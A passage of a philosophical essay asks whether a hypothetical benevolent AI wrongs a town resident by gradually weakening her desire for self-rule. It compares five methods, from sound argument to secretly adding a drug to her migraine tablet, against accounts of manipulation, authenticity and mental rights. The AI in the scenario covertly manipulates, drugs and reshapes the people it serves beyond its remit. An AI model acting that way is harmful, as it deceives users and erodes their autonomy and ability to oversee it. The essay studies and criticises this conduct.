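| Argument | Yes, if it uses sound arguments only because they work | Yes in extent, if it persists when she has heard enough | Probably not, if she hears both sides |
| Selection | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it owed her a fair selection |
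| Habituation | Yes | Yes | Only if she would have kept the desire under an open AI |
| Direct alteration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed programme | Depends on why it published the leaflet | Less clearly, since she can refuse | No, if she freely agreed |

**Argument** looks more manipulative here than on the accounts that focus on Ruth's reasoning. The AI uses only sound arguments and picks the ones that persuade her, but we aren't told why it keeps to sound ones. If it would have switched to stories as soon as they worked better, it was manipulative from the start. It is not manipulative if it gives her the main reasons on both sides and would keep doing so even if that made it somewhat less successful.

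**Selection** and **direct alteration** are straightforward cases of manipulation under Klenk's definition, because the AI chose the Sunday stories and the tablet for their effect. Renzo might hesitate to call the tablet manipulation, since it doesn't work through Ruth's reasoning, but Klenk's definition doesn't require that.

In **habituation**, a free evening does show Ruth a reason to hand over the bills, but not whether she should care about self-rule. The AI would have chosen this method either way. So on Klenk's account the AI acts manipulatively, even if Ruth turns out to be like the pianist.

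Whether the AI was indifferent in the **disclosed programme** depends on why it published the leaflet. It wasn't indifferent if it wanted people to weigh their reasons and would have given up the programme if they had refused. But if it published the leaflet because it found that townspeople put up less resistance to a programme they had voted for, then it was indifferent, because it chose the leaflet for its effect, as it did its other messages.

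## Could the new values still be people's own?

At forty-eight, Ruth says she likes her life and is glad to have fewer decisions to make. A defender of the AI could argue that, however she came to feel this way, these are her values now and nobody else is entitled to correct them. To assess this defence, we need to know how much her approval proves.

People's approval would be good evidence for the change if they approved only of good changes. But suppose one AI changes 1,000 people in a way that is good for them, another changes 1,000 people in a way that is bad for them, and 950 people in each group approve afterwards. We then can't tell from someone's approval which group she is in. Approval that the migraine tablet produced is probably like this, while approval that sound arguments produced is better evidence.

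A lack of complaints proves equally little. *Expanding the Nudge* argues that a city that takes the vending machines out of its subway stations need not frustrate anyone's preference for sweets, because people form that preference only once the machines are there. But a city that installs the machines and sells plenty of sweets satisfies its passengers too, so we can't choose between the two cities by counting disappointed passengers.

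Ruth's approval might still be relevant to whether the new values are her own. A person's values can be her own even if they are bad for her.

### How her desires fit together

On Harry Frankfurt's view, what matters is how a person's desires fit together now, regardless of how she acquired them. As Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, people have first-order desires, such as to exercise or to relax, and second-order desires about which of these should lead to action. Someone acts with free will when she acts on the desire she wants to act on and could have acted on another instead. Frankfurt accepted that somebody else may be responsible for a person's having free will in this sense.

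Ruth at forty-eight easily passes Frankfurt's test for freedom. She wants to let the AI choose her holiday, she is happy to act on that desire, and she could choose the holiday herself if she preferred. She did worse in the third year, when she let the AI choose although she wished she wouldn't. So on Frankfurt's view, the AI made Ruth less free for a while, then made her free again by removing what was left of her desire for self-rule. That is hard to accept, since her inner conflict was the last sign of that desire.

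Alfred Mele's best-known objection is about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants her to be more productive. When persuasion fails, he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values and erase any that compete with them. Beth then works as hard as Ann and approves of this on reflection. The two women are now the same in the respects that interest Frankfurt. If the love of work is Ann's own but not Beth's, the difference must be due to their pasts.

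Cyr discusses a more violent version, in which psychologists give a kind Beth the values of a killer and she murders her neighbour. The academic version is a better guide to Ruth's case because its result isn't horrifying, so horror can't explain why the new values seem alien to Beth. But Beth loses all her competing values at once, whereas Ruth loses one value over ten years and keeps her curiosity, her stubbornness and her affection for her brother. She can use these to judge what happened to her.

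John Christman proposes roughly this kind of test. He holds that a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after learning how she came to have it. If Ruth learned about the tablet, she might be furious that anyone had drugged her without asking, even though she no longer minded who chose her pension fund. If she learned about the plan behind the free evenings, she might not care. But she would once have been angry partly because she disliked other people arranging her life, and the AI has removed that dislike. So her indifference is weaker evidence that her new values are her own than her anger would be that they are not.

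Cyr defends Frankfurt using Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Brain damage has left its narrator, Mark, unable to enjoy anything. A doctor gives him an artificial network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and at first he enjoys everything. Then he gets software that lets him adjust his tastes, and he uses it to fall in love with a customer at the bookshop where he works. He worries that the choice isn't really his. Later he reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors are in his head too, and that everyone has to make a life out of such a legacy.

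Cyr argues that nobody controls the character they start life with, so everyone's earliest choices come from values that something else gave them. If this ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. Cyr concludes that people can be free even when they act from a character they didn't control, and that this applies to Beth as well as to Mark.

The argument shows that values can be a person's own even if they came from outside, but not that it makes no difference when someone removes values a person already has. A newborn has no values for its parents to erase, while Beth had values she had spent years working out. Mark also agreed to his operation and adjusted his tastes himself, so he is more like a willing member of the disclosed programme than like Ruth with her tablet.

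### Bypassing, or someone else's will?

If history matters, we need to know what in Beth's history determines whether her values are her own. Gabriel De Marco and Taylor Cyr compare two kinds of answer in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. They write about moral responsibility, which isn't quite the same as owning one's values, but both answers carry over fairly well.

On bypassing views, Beth's responsibility is undermined because her new values bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her own values. The change has to be significant, so an occasional extra urge for a snack doesn't count, but it doesn't have to be caused by a manipulator. In one case that De Marco and Cyr discuss, an electromagnetic storm turns a kind woman called Natalie into someone who kills her neighbour. On these views, she is in exactly the same position as a victim of brainwashing.

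On manipulator-focused views, the problem is that someone else deliberately shaped the person's values. Gideon Yaffe imagines a man who grew up locked in a dark room because his captor wanted to make him docile, and another who grew up in the same conditions through bad luck. The captor monitors his prisoner and would put him back on course if he began to change, but no one would do that to the unlucky man. Yaffe therefore says that "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner.

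This describes habituation well. If Ruth had started paying her own bills again in the fourth year because she missed the arithmetic, an ordinary banking app would have let her, whereas the AI would have found a more pleasant way to take them over again.

But a manipulator can die after changing his victim's values, as De Marco and Cyr point out, and his death doesn't seem to make her new values any more her own. The opposite problem arises when the AI is ready to step in if necessary, but Ruth loses interest in self-rule without any help. She would have lost interest either way, yet her indifference would surely be her own.

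Robyn Repko Waller's view avoids both problems. On her view, a person deserves less praise or blame for an action if a manipulator intended it and did something to bring it about. But then a man also deserves less praise or blame for eating a chocolate bar because a friend thought he seemed cranky and suggested it. Waller can say that the suggestion reduces his responsibility only slightly. De Marco and Cyr reply that her view doesn't explain why brainwashing reduces responsibility so much more.

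Marcela Herdova asks instead whether one person has become another's tool. Signs of this include that the other person secretly ensures that she acts a certain way, has a stake in what she does, and could have made her act differently if he had wanted to. The AI fits most of this description when it uses the tablet, although it has no stake of its own in the result. The disclosed programme fits much less well because it isn't secret.

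Accidents are awkward for views that make ownership of a value depend on what the manipulator intended. In one case, psychologists go to the wrong address and change the wrong woman. Or suppose the AI prepared its tablets for Ruth's neighbour, but a pharmacist mixed up the packets and Ruth took them. Nobody meant to change Ruth, but it would be odd to conclude that her new attitude is more her own than her neighbour's would have been.

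De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result, and that bypassing views remain viable. In a separate paper, De Marco rejects Xiaofei Liu's argument that cases like the storm support manipulator-focused views. Bypassing seems to better explain whether the values are Ruth's own, because a mix-up at the pharmacy affects her values as much as a plot would, though a plot would also give her someone to blame.

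### Sour grapes

People sometimes lose a desire because they can't satisfy it, through a process they neither notice nor control. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster names this process after the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and calls the results adaptive preferences. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

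Habituation resembles this process. Ruth doesn't notice it, and her desire adjusts to an arrangement in which handing decisions over is easier than making them herself. But she could have her decisions back tomorrow, whereas the fox can't have the grapes. Elster thought that a lack of options can't explain why someone wants to do something she is free not to do, although some other disreputable process might. Another important difference is that the AI planned Ruth's change of mind, whereas nobody planned the fox's.

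Elster offers a way to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose a woman moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer it. If she moves back and starts to prefer the country again, she was adapting. If she still prefers the city, she has learned something. Ruth's town could try this by having the AI hand everything back for six months. If people began to care about self-rule again, their indifference was only an adaptation to their circumstances. If they looked forward to the end of the six months, that would be some evidence that they had learned. The test would prove nothing about the tablet, because the tablet works whatever people have experienced.

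Enoch suggests that people may form adaptive preferences for the wrong kind of reason. The fox decides the grapes are sour because it can't reach them, which is no evidence of how they taste. He argues that adaptive preferences shaped by injustice lack autonomy, which affects how much a person gains by satisfying them and how strong the reasons are against interfering. If he is right, and the AI treated Ruth unjustly in producing her wish at forty-eight to be left as she is, that wish should count for less.

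### Can she agree to it beforehand?

Ruth's approval after the change is suspect because the change produced it. Her consent beforehand doesn't have this problem, which is the main strength of the disclosed programme. If she reads at thirty-eight that she will probably stop caring who runs her life, and decides that this would suit her, then her later indifference is something she chose. Similarly, a man who sees a therapist about his temper may eventually see no point in shouting, but he can still call his calm his own because he sought it.

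But Ruth's consent has to be valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, though they disagree much more about which influences are manipulative. If the AI spent a year sending Ruth stories of relief before giving her the leaflet, it would have undermined her consent.

Ruth also has to agree to a programme that lasts ten years. She can leave whenever she likes, but each year she wants to less. She could deal with this by setting a limit in advance. For example, she might agree to let her desire for self-rule fall by no more than half, and ask a friend in another town, where there is no such AI, to check on her every year.

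At forty-eight, Ruth might want to go further than the limit she set when she was younger. It isn't obvious that her younger self should decide this for her, any more than a woman of twenty can forbid herself to marry at forty. But the limit could still bind the AI, because it accepted her condition. Ruth may change her mind about self-rule on her own, but the AI must stop pushing her once she reaches the limit.

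A majority vote can't replace individual consent. Suppose the town's 10,000 adults vote 6,000 to 4,000 for the programme, and 1,000 of the opponents tick the box to refuse it. The other 3,000 opponents are in it anyway, perhaps because they overlooked the box or worried that ticking it would look unfriendly. The majority can decide that the town will offer the programme, just as it can decide to close a swimming pool, but it can't consent on behalf of those 3,000, because what Ruth cares about is not one of the town's common affairs.

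A critic could answer that majorities shape people's values all the time by deciding what schools teach. That may be a reason to think a vote can make the programme permissible. But an attitude doesn't become Ruth's own just because her neighbours voted for it. Refusing doesn't fully protect people either. The 1,000 who refuse keep their desire for self-rule, but they can't run the town's affairs without the other 9,000, who are losing interest in council meetings.

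### Parents, schools and neighbours

Children acquire most of their values without consenting to them. Kanwal and Tran trace the deliberate shaping of values back to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should form people's desires through habit. They note that modern democratic theorists still expect institutions to develop values such as fairness and tolerance. If values formed by habit were not people's own, hardly anyone would have values of their own.

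A natural reply is that a small child has no settled values to bypass, whereas Ruth had them at thirty-eight. This reply is awkward, though, because it also applies to a girl born in Ruth's town in the eighth year, whom the AI raises from the start to leave decisions to it. The AI removes nothing from her, so a bypassing view gives us little to object to.

Mele's case of Ernie raises the same problem. Diana, a goddess who can foresee everything, creates the fertilised egg that will become Ernie so that he will perform a particular act thirty years later. He grows up in the ordinary way, and nothing bypasses his control over his values. Many people still feel that he isn't fully responsible for the act. Manipulator-focused views can explain this by the fact that Diana planned the act.

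A more useful test may be what an upbringing leaves a child able to do. Ruth's parents gave her a value that led her to question them, among other things. The AI could similarly let the girl hear the arguments against delegating and meet people who run their own lives. If she still preferred to delegate, there would be a good case that the preference was hers. That case would be weaker if the AI had made sure the alternative never occurred to her. Some strict families also do badly by this standard, which seems right.

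Adults keep absorbing values from the places they move to and the people they marry. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. They also report that older people tend to prioritize close relationships more. Ruth might have become less keen on council meetings by forty-eight without any AI. But someone who moves abroad meets many people who want different things from her, and few of them change their plans when she resists. In Ruth's town, a single adviser influences everyone in the same direction.

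### Who directs the change?

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI risk, proposes a standard for both adults and children in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She calls a change in a person's values illegitimate if the person can't direct it and correct its course, or if something seriously impedes their ability to do so. The standard concerns only how the change came about, and she allows that a change may be more or less legitimate.

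Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley watches the videos a recommender system offers and is obsessed with jazz a few weeks later. Daniel's change is legitimate, because he directed it and could have stopped at any time, while Elsa's is not. Ammann finds Finley's case unclear, since Finley never set out to change but faced nothing like the cult's coercion.

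The tablet puts Ruth in Elsa's position or a worse one, since Elsa at least knew she had joined something. Selection and habituation make Ruth more like Finley. If she joined the disclosed programme because she suspected she cared too much about running things, she would be more like Daniel.

It is harder to say whether Ruth can correct the course of habituation. She can take back any task at any time, but she also needs a reason to do so, and the AI is removing the one she had. So Ammann's standard should protect her motive as well as her ability, at least until she has had a chance to decide whether to give the motive up.

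A commenter on Ammann's essays raised the difficulty that some changes are like crossing a hanging bridge, where it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might endorse such a change both now and with fuller knowledge, even though she couldn't steer it once it began. Ammann sees the appeal of this, but she is wary of relying on guesses about what people would endorse if they knew more. Her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process was legitimate for everyone involved. She accepts that people who follow this standard will miss some good changes, and a benevolent AI that adopted it would have to accept this too.

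Another reader pointed out that antidepressants can chemically change what people value, and that this would be hard to call illegitimate. Perhaps the difference is that patients choose to take them. But the same reader imagined a person who gets $1 million for each pill he takes, where each pill makes him 1% more like a mass murderer and makes the next one easier to take. Every decision is voluntary and informed, yet he may end up as someone he would have refused to become. People in the disclosed programme run the same risk if they renew their consent one year at a time, which is another reason for Ruth to set her limit at the start.

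One commenter's argument applies directly to a benevolent AI. The commenter argues that the problem would remain even if no company were trying to profit from changing people. Designers who wanted only what their users wanted would still have to specify which changes were legitimate, which is very difficult. If they got it slightly wrong, the AI could learn to cause illegitimate changes that nobody intended.

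### Is inauthenticity a separate problem?

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, worry that AI can cause "inauthentic value shifts" while it helps people with ordinary decisions, such as medical diagnoses. They propose that for a shift to be authentic, the person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware of it. Otherwise, she can't judge whether it fits her "practical identity", the central commitments that shape how she sees the world and acts.

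In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI, and they kept making more errors than an unassisted group after they lost its help. In another experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with a biased writing assistant. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30% noticed when it didn't.

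These experiments show that people can absorb an AI's bias without noticing, but they don't show that the effects last. Vicente and Matute tested people on only one later task. Rahman and colleagues compare the shift they measured to a compass needle that turns near a magnet and then swings back. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that many small shifts add up to a lasting change of values, but this is so far a conjecture.

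Ruth satisfies their basic condition. Her younger colleague's question could easily remind her that she once went to every meeting about the pool. She can see that she has changed, but she judges the change by a practical identity that has already lost one of its central commitments.

Buijsman and colleagues think changed values are harder to repair than lost skills. A doctor who has got worse at reading scans can practise without the AI. Someone whose values have changed may resist getting the old ones back, and if this has happened to many people, it becomes hard to tell which of their values are authentic.

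*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) answers two objections from a 2025 commentary by Aboodi. Aboodi argues that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not an independent problem. He also argues that concern with inauthenticity and autonomy is unique to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. Buijsman and colleagues had thought that people from other cultures were especially at risk, because language models tend to reflect American values. They maintain that AI designers need to take account of alienation from one's own identity.

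We can test Aboodi's first objection by imagining that Ruth's tablet weakened her desire for self-rule through a side effect that nobody knew about. Nobody would have manipulated her, but if she found out, she could reasonably wonder whether the new attitude was hers, and her doctor would have a reason to offer her a different tablet. This suggests that inauthenticity is a separate problem from manipulation. Aboodi could reply that there is no problem if Ruth likes the result. But then Beth's new love of work would not be alien to her either, and we could object only to how the dean produced it.

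The second objection is stronger against some versions of the worry than others. In a community where people expect their elders to decide, few would think Ruth had lost much. But people there might be dismayed if an AI gradually made their children care less about the elders. People who don't prize independence can still object to losing a central commitment without noticing.

Uncertainty about which values are authentic also makes such changes hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues told their AI classifier to look for value shifts that users did not endorse or that conflicted with their "authentic values", and noted that some shifts are appropriate. Ruth endorses her new attitude, so the classifier could count her change only by classing her old values as the authentic ones.

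### Influence that nobody can avoid

A defender of the AI might say that something was bound to shape Ruth's values. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges with this argument, calling many objections to nudging "a literal nonstarter" because every setting in which people choose will influence them somehow (quoted in Ivanković and Moles). Much of this influence is accidental. In *Blameworthy bumping?*, Miyata-Sturm (2019) calls unintentional influence that doesn't work through reasons "bumping", and points out that it happens constantly.

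The crowded subway car is a good reply up to a point, since unavoidable jostling doesn't justify a deliberate shove. But the comparison works less well when the AI has to make a deliberate choice. It must set some default for who pays the bills, and it can foresee how each default will affect Ruth. The AI is then like a passenger who will step on someone's foot wherever he moves, which isn't shoving. But the passenger can still ask people to move, and the AI can ask Ruth which default she prefers.

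Some people defend nudges by saying they only replace existing influences with others of a similar kind. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, argues that if this makes typical nudges innocuous, it does the same for a chemical intervention in the brain that seems clearly wrong. To adapt his point to Ruth, suppose her old migraine tablet made her slightly keener on independence, and the AI secretly replaced it with one that made her slightly less keen. The AI has only swapped one chemical influence for another, but that hardly justifies hiding the swap from her.

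### The five methods

On Frankfurt's view, Ruth's attitude at forty-eight is her own no matter which method the AI used. The table therefore compares the views on which it matters how she came to have that attitude.

| Method | Does it bypass her control over her values? | Can she direct it and correct its course? (Ammann) | Would she still accept the new attitude after learning its history? (Christman) |
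|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | No | Largely, since she can answer back, though she doesn't know the aim | Probably |
| Selection | Partly | Not well, because she doesn't know what to correct | Doubtful |
| Habituation | Partly, since she reviews each task but never the value | She keeps the ability but loses the motive | Perhaps, but her acceptance is weak evidence |
| Direct alteration | Yes | No | Probably not |
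| Disclosed programme | No, if she thought about the leaflet and agreed | Yes at first, and later if she set a limit | Yes, if she really agreed |

### If the AI strengthened the desire

Suppose Ruth's brother is her opposite. His wife chooses his clothes, his bank chooses his investments, and he has never been to a council meeting. The AI works out that he would live better if he decided more for himself and minded more when others decided for him, so it uses the same methods to strengthen his desire for self-rule. It might give him arguments for independence, send him stories on Sunday evenings about people who were proud of muddling through, make small decisions pleasant, or put an ingredient in his hay fever tablet. It could also announce a programme and let him refuse. Ten years later he goes to every meeting and complains if anybody books a restaurant without asking him.

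Many people will find this less disturbing than what happened to Ruth, but Frankfurt's view treats the two cases alike, because the brother's desires fit together as well as hers do. On bypassing views, his tablet is as bad as hers, and on manipulator-focused views, both changes result from the AI's will. Definitions of manipulation based on secrecy or on indifference to revealing reasons also treat the cases alike, since they don't depend on whether the desire gets stronger or weaker.

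The direction of the change does matter on views that take into account how much people ought to care about self-rule. If self-rule is worth caring about apart from welfare, the AI may have given Ruth a mistaken attitude and corrected her brother's. Someone who holds this view could still object to the secret tablet, but would have less reason to object to the brother's new attitude.

Under Ammann's standard, the two changes look alike at first but differ later. As the brother comes to care more about self-rule, he becomes more inclined to look into what the AI has done to him and to undo it if he disapproves, while Ruth becomes less inclined to do either.

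Judging by later approval gives the strangest result. If the brother finds out about his tablet, he will be furious, because he now hates it when anyone arranges his life without asking. Ruth will mind hers much less than she once would have. If we judged the AI by what people said afterwards, weakening the desire for self-rule would look better than strengthening it, simply because people who care less about self-rule complain less when someone interferes with it.

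Something like the brother's case may already be happening by accident. If language models reflect American values, as Buijsman and colleagues fear, they could be making people elsewhere keener on independence than their parents were. Anyone who considers that change education but considers Ruth's an intrusion needs to explain why self-rule is worth caring about.

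## If it is manipulation, is it wrong when everyone is better off?

Most of the accounts considered so far count the Sunday stories as manipulation, and most count the tablet too. The AI could admit this and ask what was wrong with it. Ruth and her neighbours live better than they did, and none of them wants the change undone.

The strength of this defence depends partly on how strict the rule against manipulation is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, the interrogator should have let the captured terrorist's bomb go off rather than manipulate her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this position is as unappealing as Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he was justified but still had a reason to prefer an honest method. If it is only presumptively wrong, the situation can cancel the objection altogether, and if it did,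 he had no such reason.

The last two views are easy to confuse because both permit what he did. In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to Sophie Gibert, Parmer (2024) distinguishes exceptions from exemptions. If a man breaks a promise to meet a friend because he has to drive a stranger to hospital, he has an exception, but he still owes his friend an apology. If the friend had released him from the promise, he would have an exemption and would owe nothing.

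On Marcia Baron's view, manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all, as when a footballer sends a goalkeeper the wrong way or an actor makes an audience cry. In other cases it is wrong, though other reasons may outweigh the wrong.

It is hard to see what could exempt the AI. The footballer's opponent has agreed to play football and the terrorist is trying to kill people, but Ruth had done nothing comparable when she was marking homework. The benefit to her looks more like a reason for an exception, so the AI has to show that it outweighs whatever is wrong with manipulating her. To judge that, we need to know what makes manipulation wrong.

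### Harm

Manipulation often harms people, for example by leading them into abusive relationships or bad contracts, and this is the most obvious reason to condemn it. But the test case assumes that the AI does Ruth no harm. If harm were the only objection, benevolent manipulation could never be even pro tanto wrong, and hardly any philosophers defend that conclusion. People who agree that a nudge helps its targets still argue about whether it wrongly manipulates them.

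A critic could say that losing self-rule harms Ruth whether or not she minds. If the loss is large enough, the AI hasn't made her better off, and she has an ordinary complaint about harm. But the critic is then rejecting the test case's assumption that she is better off, without explaining what would be wrong if she were.

Robert Noggle argues that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and mistakes are bad. This could apply to a mistake that benefits Ruth, if being mistaken is bad in itself. But it seems to leave out that manipulation is something one person does to another. Someone who discovers that another person has been using her tiredness for ten years feels that he has done something to her, whereas she would just feel silly if she discovered that she had always had the wrong date for her aunt's birthday.

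### Would an autonomous person object?

Many people would say that the AI undermined Ruth's autonomy. Sarah Buss, whose 2005 paper the encyclopedia discusses, argues that autonomy has relatively little to do with why we should not manipulate each other. She argues first that manipulation doesn't take choices away, since a manipulator usually relies on his target to choose. She also argues that an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. In the first weeks of a romance, people hide their bad moods and pretend to be less eager than they are, and few would want a love life without any of this.

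Defenders of autonomy answer the first argument by saying that a person needs more than options. If she has false information or is under pressure, she can choose for herself and still not get what she set out to get. This reply fits the Sunday stories, if they led Ruth to give up control she had meant to keep. It doesn't fit her so well at forty-eight, when she knows the facts about her pension, nobody is pressing her, and she gets what she wants.

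Ruth's wish to choose has itself been weakened, whereas manipulators are usually after something else. A customer who pays too much for a jumper still wants to choose her own jumpers, and next time she will be more careful. Ruth is more like someone who keeps her vote but has lost all interest in elections. Buss's first argument might seem especially strong in her case because she can take back any decision tomorrow, and if autonomy is a capacity, she has as much of it as ever. But if autonomy consists in actually running one's own life, she has much less, although nobody took a single choice from her.

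The argument about love is harder to answer, because love often weakens the desire for self-rule too. A woman who falls in love may stop minding that someone else picks the film or even the flat, and she would be sorry if anyone had protected her from this. Defenders of autonomy can reply that manipulation isn't wrong if an autonomous person would accept it, but then we need to know what Ruth would have accepted. At thirty-eight, she might well have accepted a man who wanted her company and made her less independent as a side effect, but she would surely have avoided one who aimed to stop her minding that he ran her life, even if he would have run it well.

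Some manipulation makes people more autonomous. A teacher might trick a student into taking a class that teaches her to think critically and gives her a wider choice of careers. Someone who objects to manipulation because it undermines autonomy can say that the teacher briefly interferes with the student's autonomy but increases it overall. That would explain why the trick seems justified even though an honest method would have been better. An AI that strengthened the desire for self-rule in Ruth's brother could use this defense, but the AI that weakened Ruth's desire could not, because at the end of the ten years she runs less of her life than she did at the start.

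### Kindness without respect

Others, including Massimo Renzo, draw on Kant to object that a manipulator treats a person as a device to operate instead of someone to reason with. Benevolence doesn't answer this objection, because a manipulator can care about people and pay close attention to them without reasoning with them.

The charge against the AI is that it changed Ruth's attitude to self-rule without involving her in the question, although she had a considered view about how much self-rule matters and could have discussed it. This charge doesn't imply that respecting Ruth means offering her nothing but arguments. Kant's picture of a rational person can seem too cold because it suggests that standard, by which her brother would fail to respect her every time he cheered her up.

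The AI's critics can be disrespectful too. The encyclopedia mentions Sarah Skwire's criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who described various sales practices as manipulative. Skwire suspected that they did so because they considered the customers' resulting choices irrational, and she thought this showed contempt for people poorer than they were. Similarly, someone who assumes that the AI must have manipulated Ruth, because no sensible woman would stop caring about self-rule, isn't taking Ruth very seriously. The complaint has to be about what the AI did, not just about how Ruth changed.

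In the opening chapter of *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) introduces two grounds for objecting to manipulation, one of which is respect. He illustrates it with a lie that a pastor told the philosopher John Rawls and other soldiers during the Second World War. The pastor said that God was aiming their bullets at the Japanese and protecting the men from Japanese ones. Rawls was furious. Sunstein thinks this was because the pastor treated the soldiers with contempt, even though he was trying to comfort them.

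Sunstein's other reason is that people usually know best what suits their own preferences and values. He presents this as an objection to paternalistic coercion, but says it also bears on what is wrong with manipulation. A shop assistant who manipulates a customer into buying a thinner coat probably doesn't know how much the customer feels the cold.

This second ground doesn't apply if the AI knows better, as the test case assumes. It knows more than Ruth about pensions and about which attitudes would make her happiest. Sunstein adds that people who choose badly can learn from their errors, but this matters less as long as the AI can choose well for them. He also suggests that people may have a right to err, or to write their own life stories. That right, if they have it, doesn't depend on their knowing best, so it remains part of the objection from respect.

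Sunstein thinks that a manipulative act can be good, for example when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health. But he is unsure about a case in his own family. His mother told his father, who had an untreatable brain tumour and about a year to live, that the doctors had found nothing serious. Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong. His father had little time left and nobody could change the diagnosis, whereas Ruth had decades ahead of her and could have acted on the truth.

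Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. So it may also matter that Sunstein's parents were married, since a wife may have a fair idea of what her husband would want her to keep from him. Ruth's town started using the AI because it was good at making decisions, and nobody asked it to change what the residents care about. On Greenspan's view, the AI exceeded the terms of its relationship with the town unless it ran the disclosed programme, for which it asked permission.

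### Which right could the AI have infringed?

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Parmer describes her examples, in which one person makes another reason worse and, in Gibert's view, does nothing wrong. A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing safe so that he tries something foolish. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity, and owes him no apology.

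Parmer replies that manipulation could still be wrong by default. Some of these tactics are controversial, and sports have penalties for unsportsmanlike conduct. Where people do accept manipulation, a convention may explain why. Boxers may knock each other out because they have agreed to box, but this doesn't make it all right to knock people out elsewhere. The hostage-taker has forfeited his claim against being manipulated, just as he has forfeited his claim against being locked up, and the police don't owe him an apology for either.

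None of these exemptions applies to Ruth, so the dispute affects her case less than it might. If manipulation is wrong by default, the AI wronged her, and the next question is whether the benefits outweighed that wrong. If Gibert is correct, we first have to find a right that the AI infringed.

Parmer complains that Gibert brings in rights whenever she needs them. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds it odd to accept that right while denying a right against manipulation. So if we use a right to explain Ruth's case, we should have some independent reason to accept that right.

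The tablet infringes her right to decide what goes into her body, but that can't be the only objection. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (Ratoff 2024) compares two baristas, an example from Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg. One secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a sad customer's coffee, and the other secretly puts a mild asthma drug in a wheezy customer's. Both customers feel better, and the drugs interfere with their bodies to a similar degree, but giving the antidepressant seems worse.

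Douglas thinks the explanation is a right against interference with one's mind. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), he imagines a gloomy man called Lucien, who won't see a counsellor. While Lucien sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and stimulates his brain, which lifts his mood for a week and has no other direct effects. Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien, and he changes the case several times to find out why.

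Douglas changes the case to test three possible explanations of why the treatment is wrong. The first is that it reduces Lucien's control over his mood, so Douglas supposes that a brain tumour was causing the gloom and Lucien had no control over it anyway. The treatment still seems wrong. The second is that somebody else is now determining Lucien's mood, so Douglas supposes that a barista was already doing this by drugging his coffee. The third is that the treatment affects how Lucien will reason and choose when he wakes up, so Douglas supposes that it only makes some dull dreams less gloomy, and that Lucien never remembers them. Even then, Douglas thinks the housemate does Lucien a mild wrong. Altering his brain to the same extent without changing any mental state would be less intrusive, so the wrong isn't only to his body.

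If Douglas is right, a change to someone's mind can wrong that person even if it benefits them and leaves their autonomy intact. The tablet would then wrong Ruth even if Buss's arguments succeeded. But Douglas's argument depends on our sharing his reaction to the cases. If someone thinks that improving a forgotten dream wrongs nobody, that case gives them no reason to accept the right he proposes, though they may still find the original case troubling.

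In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas also argues from self-ownership that people own themselves and therefore their minds, and that others may not interfere with what they own. He thinks this right against interference covers some changes made through processes that don't respond to the reasons for and against the change. Drugs and brain stimulation are the clearest examples, but he also includes some conditioning, such as the use of loot boxes (prizes with unknown contents) in computer games.

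Ratoff's version of the right is simpler and probably broader. He describes a traveller who has decided against a Covid vaccine. While the traveller sleeps at an airport, a stranger uses a magnetic device to implant a desire for the vaccine, and the traveller gets vaccinated as soon as he lands. Ratoff says the stranger has wronged him, even though he is better off, because people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons. On this view, nobody may change an adult's mind without consent except by giving reasons. Shouting good arguments from a soapbox is permissible, even to people who would rather not hear them.

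Ratoff understands reasons so broadly that he counts the smell of fresh bread as a reason to feel hungry. By that standard, a free evening is certainly a reason for Ruth to enjoy handing over the bills. It is harder to see how it could be a reason for her to stop caring who runs her life, so habituation probably also infringes the right he describes.

Both philosophers think people can waive these rights. Douglas's example is a patient who agrees, while well, that a doctor may sedate him if he becomes delirious. Ruth could waive her right by joining the disclosed programme, provided she understood what it would lead to. The table shows which rights each method seems to infringe.

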